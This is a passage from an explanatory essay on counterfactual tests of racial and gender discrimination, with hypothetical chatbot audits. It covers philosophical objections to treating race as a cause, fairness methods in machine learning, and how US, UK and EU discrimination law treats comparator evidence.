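Kohler-Hausmann objects that the sticks affect one another, so changing one may alter what the others do. Mossé and colleagues illustrate a version of this worry with an experiment that floods a city's employers with résumés from people named Jamal. Employers might then revise their idea of how common the name is among Black people, which would change what the name conveys to them. Small experiments avoid this problem. A chatbot test also avoids it, however many times it is run, if the operator doesn't train the model on the test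 conversations, because replying to prompts doesn't change the model's associations with the name. However, the sticks can still affect one another within a single prompt.

Weinberger keeps race as a cause and treats the name as a signal of it. Names normally carry information about race because parents in different groups tend to choose different ones. A researcher who assigns names at random breaks that link for the invented applicants, but the employer doesn't know this and responds as if the link still held. The experiment is informative about race because of this, not because employers care about names as such. Weinberger adds that a socially constructed category need not be identical to the signs by which people recognise it. Money, for example, is socially constructed but doesn't consist of the pictures on banknotes.

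This describes well what happens when an auditor changes a name in a chatbot's memory, but it answers the four-step argument less completely. Mossé and colleagues point out that Weinberger would have to treat every trait that threatens modularity as a mere signal of race, including a person's schooling, wealth and social position. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, which is the thin view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

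### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues accept that names and schooling may be part of race, but argue that race can still be a cause. They begin with a bird that has learned to peck at red objects. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can explain the peck by saying that the object was crimson or that it was red. Changing the object from red to blue would also change its shade, so a single model with both "red" and "crimson" as separate causes would violate modularity. But the object's red color still causes the bird to peck.

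The solution is to use two models. The detailed one has shades such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, and the simpler one has only red and blue. A rule called an alignment translates between them by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The simpler model is a correct summary if it doesn't matter which shade produced the colour:

$$P(\text{peck} \mid do(\text{crimson})) = P(\text{peck} \mid do(\text{scarlet})) = P(\text{peck} \mid do(\text{red}))$$

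Here $do$ means that someone sets the colour rather than observes it. Cyan and turquoise must agree with blue in the same way. Mossé and colleagues call this condition causal consistency. Colour and pecking are modular within each model, since someone can paint the object without touching the bird. Colour and shade are not modular with respect to each other, but they never appear in the same model.

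Race can work the same way. The simpler model contains race, while the detailed model contains names, ancestry, appearance, schooling and whatever else a theory of race includes. Changing a person's race means changing some of these details so that the person falls into another racial category. The four-step argument fails because it requires race and all its parts to appear in one model.

The reply shows that race can be a cause, but it doesn't show that any particular test has measured its effect. If the bird pecked at crimson objects and ignored scarlet ones, "red" would be a poor description of what made it peck. Similarly, changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé and changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, may both suggest a Black applicant but may have different effects. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, but somebody has to decide how much disagreement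 is acceptable and how to combine the different effects. They leave open whether any plausible account of race would pass this consistency test across many settings.

An auditor can check whether different cues to the same attribute have consistent effects. Suppose that changing Ashley's stored name to a man's name lowers her chance of cautious advice by 15 percentage points, changing her pronouns lowers it by 14, and stating explicitly that she is a man lowers it by 16. "Gender" is then a fair summary of what the chatbot responds to. If the three changes were −15, 0 and +10 points, their average of about −2 would describe none of them, and the auditor should report each cue's effect separately. Tonneau and colleagues' results for race looked more like the second case, since different cues often favoured different groups. Their results give some experimental support to the objection that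 a name isn't race, at least for the models they tested.

Mossé and colleagues also use their two levels to answer a related argument about sex by Dembroff and colleagues (2020). Dembroff and colleagues think that claims of discrimination explain what a category involves, not what a trait caused. In their example, Oona's parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". This explanation refers to what society expects of children, not just to her age in years.

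According to Mossé and colleagues, this combines two causal questions. One is whether Oona's parents would have let her watch if she had been an adult, with the changes in her relationships that adulthood brings. The other is whether they would have let her watch if society had different rules for children. The same distinction applies to Ashley. An auditor can investigate whether the chatbot would have given her bolder advice under a man's name, but can't find out by editing her prompt what it would have written if it had been trained on texts from a society without stereotypes about women at work.

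People who accept all this can still disagree about which traits belong to the category. Mossé and colleagues give the example of *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which US Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether to hold a gay man's sexual orientation fixed when imagining him as a woman.

### Would she still be the same person?

Changing someone's race or sex may also change so much else that the result is no longer the same person. Kohler-Hausmann finds it meaningless to speak of a white Eddie Murphy, because living as a Black man in the United States formed every aspect of the man we know. A version of Ashley who grew up as a boy might have had other friends, studied something else and never worked in an office. It isn't obvious that this man would be Ashley, or that a chatbot's responses to him would be relevant to her complaint.

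Weinberger answers that the comparison is informative if someone can vary race independently of the person's other characteristics. This holds whether or not the two versions count as the same individual. If every other characteristic had to change as well, the comparison would be useless, because any of them could explain the different outcome. The objection is therefore serious when the imagined change goes far back in a person's life, and much less serious when the change is recent and small.

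Complaints of discrimination usually require us to imagine only a small change. Weinberger discusses a job applicant whom an employer rejected last week. She isn't asking whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, since in that life she might never have applied. In 2013, the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagined an experiment that altered a fetus's genes to change the child's race. Even if this were possible, it would be the wrong test for such complaints because it would measure the effect of an entire life.

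Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness is more vulnerable to this objection than a simple swap test, because it keeps only the unobserved background facts, $U$, the same. If $U$ includes a stable temperament or talent, the definition can reasonably be seen as still concerning one person. But if sex has shaped nearly everything about Ashley, $U$ contains very little that connects her with the imagined man.

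### Does machine learning rely on an incoherent idea of race?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, make a broader criticism of that definition and similar methods. In one of their examples, an algorithm refuses a mortgage to Nora, a Latina who earns $40,000 a year. She might be told that she would have received the loan if she had earned $60,000, or if she had not been Latina. The second explanation requires a version of Nora who is not Latina, and Kasirzadeh and Smart ask which theory of race could describe that person.

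Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three theories of race. On the biological view, races are natural groups with shared inherited features. Racial sceptics think that no such groups exist and conclude that there are no races. Social constructivists think that history and power created racial categories, and that people still need the concept to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that a sceptic has no race to change in a counterfactual, and that a constructivist can't separate race from the social conditions that give it meaning. Only the biological view seems to allow changing a person's race, and it is scientifically outdated. They conclude that counterfactual methods may require an incoherent theory of what social categories are.

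The argument about sceptics is weak, because a false belief can have real effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She can study how people treat a woman they take for a witch without believing in witches herself. Similarly, a sceptic about race can ask how an algorithm treats people whom others classify as Latina. The argument about constructivists is essentially the modularity argument again, and the two-level model is a good answer to it.

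Unlike many swap tests, Kusner and colleagues' definition does not hold all of a person's other features fixed, as their car-insurance example shows. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe it as if it did, but they also make a fairer version of the criticism, which is that somebody has to know which features depend on race and which don't. A causal model can't supply that information by itself.

Their other main argument concerns similarity. On a view associated with the philosopher David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which its condition is met. But similarity is vague. Most people would accept that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. A crude measure of similarity makes this claim false, because a world in which the button failed would be far more like ours than a world after a nuclear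 war.

In one possible world, Nora isn't Latina but has the same income and address. In another, she isn't Latina and her income and address are more typical of the group she belongs to there. The algorithm might refuse the loan in the first world and grant it in the second. Neither world is clearly closer to the actual one, so whether Nora would have gotten the loan if she weren't Latina has no definite answer until someone says which world they mean.

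Kasirzadeh and Smart's practical advice is milder than the charge of incoherence. They want developers to say what they take race to be, whom they consulted, which features they kept the same and why, and whether their choice could itself do harm. An auditor can answer most of these questions in a page or two. The answers may still be wrong, but they let others see what the result depends on.

### Which objections apply to a chatbot?

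Holland's objection doesn't apply to an audit of a language model, because the unit is the model and an auditor can give it a prompt with either name as many times as necessary. The question of personal identity doesn't arise either, because only the text changes and Ashley stays as she is. Modularity also holds for the words themselves, since replacing a name leaves the other words in place.

So the effect of the edit, such as the 15-point difference between Ashley and Anthony, is well defined. People can still dispute whether to call that difference an effect of gender. Testing several names for each gender doesn't settle whether an edit that leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged captures what gender is.

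The best reason to think that this problem survives comes from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's work on perceived race. They discuss studies of whether prosecutors charge Black and white arrestees differently. These studies usually aim to measure

$$E\,[\,Y_i(D=b,\, X=x) - Y_i(D=w,\, X=x)\,]$$

where $E$ is the average over cases, $Y_i$ is the decision in case $i$, $D$ is the race that the prosecutor perceives, Black ($b$) or white ($w$), and $X$ is everything else in the file. The formula implies that $x$ is the same in both halves. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that for the prosecutor it is not. A clean record is more surprising in someone from a group that the police arrest more often, so "no prior arrests" can suggest something different about a Black arrestee and a white one. If both files give the place of arrest as Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may find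 the Black arrestee's presence there ordinary and the white arrestee's odd. Making the files the same in one respect has made the two people different in another.

They therefore replace $x$ with two values, $bx$ and $wx$, to show that the prosecutor sees a Black person or a white person with this record, never the record alone. Ursula would have the same difficulty. She might show people a woman who waves a stick and moves her lips, sometimes in a pointed hat and sometimes in a flat one. They would see a witch casting a spell in the pointed hat and a woman talking to herself in the flat one, even though Ursula could describe both as the same action by two kinds of women.

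This argument also threatens Greiner and Rubin's reply to Holland, because it implies that perceived race is as hard to isolate as race itself. The argument has some support from psychology. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite research in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black.

A chatbot did something similar with at least one prompt. In Eloundou and colleagues' "ece" request, the name affected which subject the model took "ece" to mean. This can happen without the model having beliefs about women or men, as long as its response to one part of a prompt depends on another part.

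Suppose that Ashley's question about promotion includes the sentence "My manager says I'm too aggressive." An auditor tests the prompt with and without it.

| Prompt | Cautious advice, Ashley | Cautious advice, Anthony | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 42% | 40% | 2 points |
| With the sentence | 55% | 40% | 15 points |

The sentence doesn't change Anthony's result, and the name makes little difference without the sentence, but together they add 15 points. Statisticians would call this an interaction, a term Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dislike because it suggests two factors that each have their own meaning before they combine. In their view, a manager who calls a woman aggressive is saying something different from one who calls a man aggressive.

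The result for Ashley's case is 15 points, because her prompt contained the sentence. A company might argue that the true effect of gender is the 2 points in the first row, which removes the complication, but that row describes a question she didn't ask. One could also change the manager's comment to what a manager would typically say about a man, but that would raise Kasirzadeh and Smart's questions about similarity. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that holding everything else equal is a choice and not a requirement of causal inference.

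The 15 points also don't show that the chatbot treated Ashley unfairly. It may have recognised a common stereotype and advised her to ask for specific examples before making her case, which would be useful even if a judge classed the reply as cautious. Or it may have accepted the criticism and told her to be less demanding. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same point about prosecutors. If prosecutors charged white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of prior arrests, nobody could call this discrimination against white people without deciding whether prosecutors may take into account that Black people are policed more heavily. Before saying that Ashley suffered discrimination, an auditor likewise needs a view on what a good adviser would tell a woman whose manager had called her aggressive, and what the same adviser would tell a man in that position.

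## Which other traits should change along with race or gender?

Latoya wants to borrow $50,000 to open a bakery and asks a chatbot to help with the loan application. She gives her postcode, which is in a largely Black area, and mentions that she went to a historically Black college. The chatbot sometimes drafts an application for the full amount and sometimes advises her to ask for less. An auditor can change the stored name from Latoya to Emily and leave the rest of the prompt alone. But the new user is then a white woman from a largely Black area who went to a historically Black college, and few white users fit that description.

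The auditor therefore tests every combination. In this invented example, the table shows how often the chatbot recommends the full amount.

| Home area | College | Latoya | Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largely Black | Historically Black | 50% | 51% |
| Largely Black | Other | 54% | 55% |
| Largely white | Historically Black | 66% | 67% |
| Largely white | Other | 70% | 71% |

Suppose the auditor decided in advance to object only to differences of more than 10 percentage points. The chatbot passes if only the name changes, because the difference is 1 point, but it fails if the name, area and college change together, because the difference is then 21 points.

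### All-else-equal, within-race and mixed effects

Leavitt treats these as different effects of race, each of them a genuine causal effect. In his main example, a prosecutor reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. The file gives the arrestee's race $z$ (1 for Black, 0 for white) and other features $v$, such as the place of arrest and any prior record. If $y_i(z,v)$ is the decision in case $i$, an effect of race in that case is

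$$y_i(1,v) - y_i(0,v')$$

The two files must differ in race, but this definition does not require $v$ and $v'$ to be the same. A researcher can compare a Black and a white arrestee who were both arrested in Brownsville, or a Black arrestee in Brownsville with a white arrestee on the Upper East Side, a rich and mostly white part of Manhattan.

Critics of causal models object that race partly consists of such features. Leavitt replies that whether someone counts as Black or white depends on their actual or presumed descent, which can stay the same while the place of arrest changes. A white person arrested in Brownsville is unusual but still white, so every combination of race and other features makes sense.

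The all-else-equal effect gives both races the same features and averages over them:

$$\text{AEE} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_v \bigl[y_i(1,v) - y_i(0,v)\bigr]\,\rho(v)$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases and $\rho(v)$ is the weight given to each set of features, which is the same for both races. The within-race effect gives each race its own weights:

$$\text{AEWR} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl[\sum_v y_i(1,v)\,q_1(v) - \sum_v y_i(0,v)\,q_0(v)\Bigr]$$

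The weights $q_1(v)$ and $q_0(v)$ can reflect how common each set of features is among Black and white arrestees. A mixed effect holds some features equal and lets the rest vary with race. In a study of police violence, for example, a researcher might hold fixed whether a civilian was openly carrying a weapon but let clothing and neighbourhood vary with race.

In Latoya's case, suppose that 70 per cent of Black users and 10 per cent of white users who ask such questions live in largely Black areas. Suppose also that 25 per cent of these Black users and 1 per cent of these white users went to historically Black colleges, and that area and college are unrelated within each group. The all-else-equal effect is 1 point whatever the weights, because Emily's rate is 1 point higher in every row. The within-race effect is 11.6 points, because the average rate is 57.8 per cent under Latoya's name and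 69.4 per cent under Emily's. If the auditor holds college equal and lets only area vary with race, the difference is 10.6 points.

Researchers often defend the all-else-equal design as a requirement of credible research. Leavitt argues that this confuses two conditions. Every prosecutor must have the same chance of receiving a particular file. Otherwise, harsh prosecutors might get more Black arrestees' files, which would make race look more important than it is. But race doesn't have to be unrelated to neighbourhood in the files. As long as prosecutors have decided some cases with every relevant combination of race and neighbourhood, a researcher can weight the results as if the two were related or unrelated.

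A chatbot auditor can easily meet the first condition by giving every version of the prompt to the same model. The weights are harder to obtain because the chatbot's replies contain no information about where people live or which colleges they attended.

Leavitt also considers files that give only a name. A prosecutor who reads "DeShawn" may assume a neighbourhood as well as a race, so the researcher no longer controls which features stay the same. If Latoya hadn't given her postcode, the chatbot might have responded as if she lived in a largely Black area because of her name. Changing only the name could then have produced part of the within-race effect.

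### Two answers from one experiment with Hispanic voters

Leavitt shows how much the choice can matter by re-analysing an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024). Hispanic adults in the United States listened to a campaign speech by a fictional politician, either Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences in Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version. Listeners rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined trust, liking, voting intention and feeling represented.

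For the main comparison, Leavitt used only the versions with Spanish. The weights came from 126 US House candidates who aired advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating, Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of Anglo campaigners | 96% | 4% |
| Share of Hispanic campaigners | 17% | 83% |

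With each group's own weights, the Hispanic candidate's average is $0.17 \times 0.49 + 0.83 \times 0.62 = 0.60$, and the Anglo candidate's is $0.96 \times 0.49 + 0.04 \times 0.63 = 0.50$. The within-race effect is therefore 0.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15). The all-else-equal effect of −0.01 (interval −0.05 to 0.03) is indistinguishable from zero.

Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates who speak Spanish with a native accent, as most Hispanic candidates do. A sceptic could reply that the voters liked the accent itself, since they rewarded the Anglo candidate for it just as much. Both would accept the numbers in the table but disagree about whether a native accent is part of what makes someone a Hispanic candidate.

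The experiment gives the sceptic less support than the table suggests. Listeners preferred the Hispanic candidate even when both candidates spoke entirely in English. Giving the candidates the same accent also made their races harder to tell apart. When the accent was native, 35 per cent of listeners thought the Anglo candidate was Hispanic, compared with 8 per cent when the speech was in English.

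### Flipping one feature or updating the others

Machine-learning researchers face the same choice when they test a decision about one person. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, give the example of a bank that rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. An all-else-equal test compares the rejection rate of women like her with that of men who have similar finances. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead use a causal model to estimate that, as a man, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They then compare the rejection rate of women like her with that of men whose finances are close to those estimates.

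Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both methods on data about 21,790 law school applicants, with an admission rule that used grades and test scores but not race or sex. With comparison groups of 15, the all-else-equal test flagged 33 non-white applicants as possible victims of discrimination, while the test with updated traits flagged 256. For women the counts were nearly the same, 77 and 78. Because the rule did not use race, changing an applicant's race alone could not have changed any decision. Most of the additional cases therefore depend on the causal model's estimates of the grades and scores that non-white applicants would have had if they were white. They acknowledge that no one can check such a model against a known truth.

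The auditor in Latoya's case can make a similar estimate. The within-race effect of 11.6 points is an average over many possible users, but Latoya is known to live in a largely Black area. Suppose the group differences in area and college reflect the effect of race, and that being white would never have moved anyone into a largely Black area or a historically Black college. Of every 70 Black users in largely Black areas, 10 would then still have lived in one if they had been white, so Latoya would have lived elsewhere with probability $60/70$, or 86 per cent. By the same reasoning, she would have gone to another kind of college with probability $24/25$, or 96 per cent. Her expected rate as a white user is

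$$51 + 0.86 \times 16 + 0.96 \times 4 \approx 69 \text{ per cent}$$

which is 19 points higher than her actual rate. This is the comparison that Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness calls for.

A causal model takes work to build, so some researchers use a language model to predict which traits would change. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, compared this method with a simple flip, which changes only race. They studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, using records of children with possible urinary infections and of criminal defendants. In the language-model method, a small Llama model also changed any features it predicted race would affect. The researchers then discarded records that conflicted with a causal graph that software had learned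 from the data. This removed 32 per cent of the children's records and 23 per cent of the defendants'.

For each method, they measured how changing race shifted TabPFN's internal activity, then adjusted that activity to reduce the effect of race on its predictions. With flipped records, the adjustment reduced the average effect by 9 to 15 percentage points in three of four tests but raised it by 16.5 points in the fourth. With updated records, it reduced the effect in all four tests, though only by 2 to 9 points. Accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points with updated records, compared with up to 5.5 with flipped records.

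Anderson and colleagues suggest that flipping race alone creates unrealistic records, so the adjustment partly corrects for this lack of realism rather than for race. That is plausible, but the two sets of records also differed in size and filtering. The Llama model was instructed to make minimal changes and avoid stereotypical effects, which may have kept its records close to simple flips.

### Counting only the unfair paths

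Updating every trait treats every effect of race on a decision as equally objectionable. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider this too strict. In the Berkeley admissions case, they see nothing unfair in the part of the gender gap that came from women's choice of department. They propose changing the protected attribute only along the paths judged unfair. If every path counts as unfair, this is the same as counterfactual fairness, according to *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022).

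In Latoya's case, race can affect the advice directly through her name, through her area or through her college. Suppose the auditor considers the first two unfair and the third acceptable. The comparison is then with

$$Y_{a'}(N_{a'},\, C_a)$$

where $Y$ is the chatbot's advice, $a$ is Latoya's actual race and $a'$ is the other one. $N_{a'}$ is the area where she would have lived as a white woman, and $C_a$ is the college she actually attended. The difference is about 15 points, and the chatbot fails. If the auditor accepts the effect of area but not that of college, the difference is 5 points, and the chatbot passes.

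The auditor needs a reason for choosing which traits to change and which to keep fixed. A home postcode is weak evidence of whether someone can run a bakery, but the postcode of the planned shop could reasonably affect the expected sales. If Latoya had studied business, her course might matter, but that wouldn't be a reason to consider whether her college was historically Black.

One path can also run through another. If poor schools in Latoya's area limited her choice of college, her college partly reflects where she lived. In such cases, Chiappa and Gillam correct the later trait by removing only the part that came through the unfair path. An auditor could do the same for her college, but would need to know how much the area affected her choice.

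*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies this approach to text. In its example, an analyst wants invented life stories in which sex has no direct effect on employment or salary but may affect both through education. The researchers call the exception for education a business necessity, a legal term for a factor that a decision-maker may justifiably use even if it produces a disparity. Their system adjusts real population data to remove the unwanted effects, draws a person's traits from the adjusted data, and has a language model write the story.

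When Okanović and colleagues removed every effect of the attribute, the remaining gap between groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed the path through education, a salary gap remained, as intended. The method requires relevant population data and a credible causal diagram. They also give a condition under which data can identify the permitted effects. An analyst who permits a trait must also permit any trait that influences it and is affected by the attribute. So if Latoya's area affected her choice of college, permitting college but not area would require stronger assumptions.

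### Keeping race fixed and changing something else

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, avoid changing race at all. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which start from a different outcome and trace back what would have had to be different to produce it. For Latoya, this means asking what about her, other than her race, would have had to be different for the chatbot to recommend the full amount.

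A standard counterfactual changes one thing from outside and leaves everything before it as it was. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the causal rules and changes the starting conditions. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, illustrate the difference with three quantities:

$$X = U_X, \qquad Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = X + Y + U_Z$$

The background values are $U_X = 1$, $U_Y = 1$ and $U_Z = -1$, so $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$. If someone had set $Y$ to 3 from outside, $Z$ would have been 3. In backtracking, $Y$ reaches 3 through a change in the background values. If $U_Y$ had been higher, $Z$ would again have been 3. If $U_X$ had been higher instead, $Z$ would have been 4, and if both had been somewhat higher, $Z$ could have been 3.5. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) shows that the standard answer is always one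 of the backtracking solutions when the background values can be worked out exactly from the data.

Bynum and colleagues use this idea to define opportunity and effort. In their simplest example, an employer hires everyone in the majority group and only the qualified people in the minority. A minority applicant can get the job only by being qualified, while a majority applicant gets it either way. Let $S$ be the traits that a person could change and that count as part of their opportunity. Let $I$ stand for everything known about one individual, including the outcome they actually got. An algorithm gives that individual equal opportunity if, for every possible outcome $y^*$,

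$$P(S^* \mid y^*, I) = P(S^* \mid y^*)$$

Asterisks mark values in the imagined worlds. The left side describes this person in the worlds where they get outcome $y^*$, and the right side describes the whole population in those worlds. Effort is the distance between a person's present traits and the traits they would need.

This method doesn't require anyone to say what Latoya would have been like as a white woman, so it avoids the objection that race can't change separately from other traits. It can also give her more useful information. If each additional $1,000 of savings she mentions raises the rate at which the chatbot recommends the full amount by 2 percentage points, she would need another $10,000 to raise that rate from 50 to 70 per cent.

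Whether this is unfair depends on which traits the auditor decides Emily should share with her. If Emily had the same area and college, she would need another $9,500, so the gap is only $500. If Emily lived in a largely white area and had gone to another kind of college, she would already be at 71 per cent and would need nothing. Bynum and colleagues leave a similar choice to the person applying their method, who sets the baseline for comparing individuals' effort.

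The auditor must also decide which background conditions may vary in the imagined worlds. In *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, De Aguas and Jullum (2026) argue that letting all of them vary may be too permissive, since some have nothing to do with the outcome. They let the analyst choose which ones can vary, but too narrow a choice may leave no solution. If only Latoya's college could change, for example, her rate would rise to 54 per cent but could not reach 70. Even after the analyst chooses, data generally can't determine how likely each alternative should be.

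Backtracking also doesn't establish whether the chatbot treated Latoya differently because of her race. Bynum and colleagues tested their equal-opportunity criterion on law school data. When they counted entrance exam scores as part of a person's opportunity, even a model that made random predictions failed, because exam scores already differed between racial groups and no change to the model could remove that difference. A chatbot can therefore fail this criterion because of unequal conditions in society, so failure isn't necessarily evidence that the chatbot did anything wrong.

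### Which moral or legal view supports each choice?

| What changes for Latoya | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 1 point | Pass |
| Name and the effect of race on college | 5 points | Pass |
| Name and the effect of race on area | 15 points | Fail |
| Name and both effects | 19 points | Fail |

Someone who thinks discrimination means treating otherwise identical people differently because of race should change only the name. This fits the legal idea of direct discrimination and the view that race is only membership of a group. But changing only the name misses any disadvantage Latoya faces because of her postcode, even if the chatbot responds to the postcode because of who usually lives there.

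People who think institutions shouldn't pass on the effects of past injustice have reason to change the area and college too. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed their method for indirect discrimination in European Union law, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Leavitt's within-race effect also suits people who regard the associated traits as part of race. One drawback is that a chatbot can fail the audit because of conditions it did not create, although it can still make those conditions worse by giving people from poorer areas more timid advice.

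The intermediate choices suit people who think some differences justify unequal treatment. Leavitt cites the US Institute of Medicine, which in 2002 excluded differences due to clinical needs and patients' preferences from its definition of racial disparities in health care. Researchers who follow that definition hold health equal and let income vary with race. Someone who thinks of race as more than group membership can also make this choice, because a trait can be part of race and still be a fair reason to treat two patients differently.

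Backtracking best fits the view that fairness means an equal chance to reach a good outcome without extra effort. It would suit Latoya if she mainly wanted to know how to get better advice, but not if she wanted to show that a white user would have received it.

Leavitt suggests either reporting several effects side by side or choosing one and defending it. An auditor who chooses after seeing the results can pick the effect that gives the verdict they prefer.

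## What does discrimination law ask of evidence about one person?

Ashley's lawyer would want to know who ran the chatbot and what its reply affected before looking at any probabilities. Most discrimination laws cover only particular activities, such as hiring and lending, so a reply can be unfair without being illegal.

### Which replies does the law cover?

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers, employment agencies and unions from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lenders, including those that lend to businesses. The Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes and related activities, according to the federal housing department (HUD, 2026). So if Ashley's employer has a chatbot rank candidates for promotion, or a bank's chatbot rejects Latoya's application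 for a bakery loan, an audit of the chatbot's reply could become evidence in a lawsuit.

The operator of a general-purpose chatbot is neither Ashley's employer nor Latoya's lender. It also has no say in Ashley's promotion, so the chatbot's timid career advice almost certainly gives her no claim under Title VII.

Some cases fall in between. Ashley's employer might provide the chatbot as part of its career training. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer must show some harm to the terms or conditions of her job, but the harm need not be serious. Consistently worse advice from an employer's own chatbot might meet that standard, though a single paragraph of overly cautious advice probably wouldn't. Before Latoya applies for credit, a bank's chatbot might advise her to ask for less. US credit rules forbid lenders to discourage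 applicants on prohibited grounds, but Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, reports that a federal rule issued in April 2026 narrowed this ban. Advice that never mentions race may now fall outside it.

A user could also complain as a customer. The federal law on public accommodations applies to places such as hotels and restaurants, and it doesn't prohibit sex discrimination. Section 1981, an 1866 statute, gives people of every race the same right to make contracts and enjoy their benefits. Latoya could try to use it if she pays for her chatbot and gets worse advice than white subscribers, but Ashley couldn't, because it doesn't prohibit sex discrimination either. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act does, and it applies to businesses of every kind, although claimants generally have to prove that the discrimination was intentional. An American operator might argue that the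 First Amendment protects its chatbot's advice as speech.

British law suits Ashley better. The Equality Act 2010 covers services to the public, paid or free, and counts providing a lower-quality service than usual as refusing it. European Union directives on race and sex also cover services. The sex directive excludes the content of media and advertising, and an operator might claim that exception. EU law prohibits discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation only at work, but many member states extend that protection to other areas.

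A claimant also has to sue the right company. The employer or lender is the obvious defendant, but software vendors may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US judge let the case proceed on the theory that a vendor can act as an employer's agent.

### How do courts imagine the other case?

Under the but-for test, something is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the 2020 case about a gay man's dismissal, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that judges applying the test should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*). The Court imagined an employer with two workers who are both attracted to men and differ only in sex. If the employer fires the man for this attraction and keeps the woman, his sex is a but-for cause of his dismissal.

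An outcome can have several but-for causes. In another of the Court's examples, a crash happens both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal. An employer therefore can't escape liability by pointing to a second cause. If Ashley's employer ran the chatbot, the employer couldn't defend itself by showing that her remark about her manager also made the advice more cautious.

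Taken literally, the but-for test is a response-level test because it concerns the outcome that actually occurred. Title VII also has a less demanding standard. Since 1991, an employee can win by proving that sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors played a part. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the employee can still get a court order and legal fees, but not damages.

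A prompt-level test fits this standard fairly well, because it can show that Ashley's name made the model more likely to be cautious. Whether this particular reply would have changed is harder to establish, but that question is left to the second stage, where the employer has the burden of proof. Latoya would not have this advantage in a claim under Section 1981. In *Comcast* (2020), the National Law Review reports, the Supreme Court held that the claimant must prove but-for causation and carries that burden throughout the lawsuit.

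American claims of unequal treatment usually also require proof of a discriminatory motive. A court can't question a model about its motives, and the company that runs it may not have known about the bias. A claimant could argue that a company that feeds names into a model and acts on the results treats people differently because of their names, regardless of intent. This argument is easier to make if the company kept using the model after seeing an audit.

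British courts can find direct discrimination without a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council wanted to help people with low incomes. The House of Lords still found direct discrimination, because the man would have swum free but for his sex.

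The Equality Act defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than one "treats or would treat others". EU law similarly compares a person with how another "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The words "would treat" and "would be treated" allow for a hypothetical comparator, an imagined person who differs from the claimant only in the protected attribute, so Ashley doesn't have to find a man who asked the same question. A tribunal has to guess how a human manager would have treated such a man, often from how the manager treated people in roughly similar positions, but an auditor can test directly how a chatbot treats the comparator.

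The Equality Act requires that there be no material difference between the two people's circumstances, but *James* shows that judges don't hold everything else equal. They refused to compare the 61-year-old man with a woman who was also below pension age, because pension age itself depended on sex. Under that comparison, both would have paid and the court would have found no discrimination. A postcode is different because people of any race can live in the same area, so Latoya would probably need to claim indirect discrimination to challenge its effect.

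The Act also covers mistakes about a person's sex, so if a chatbot misidentifies a man called Ashley as a woman, he can base a discrimination claim on that perceived sex.

### Can group statistics prove an individual claim?

Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, concerns rules that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. In the leading American case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an electricity company required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

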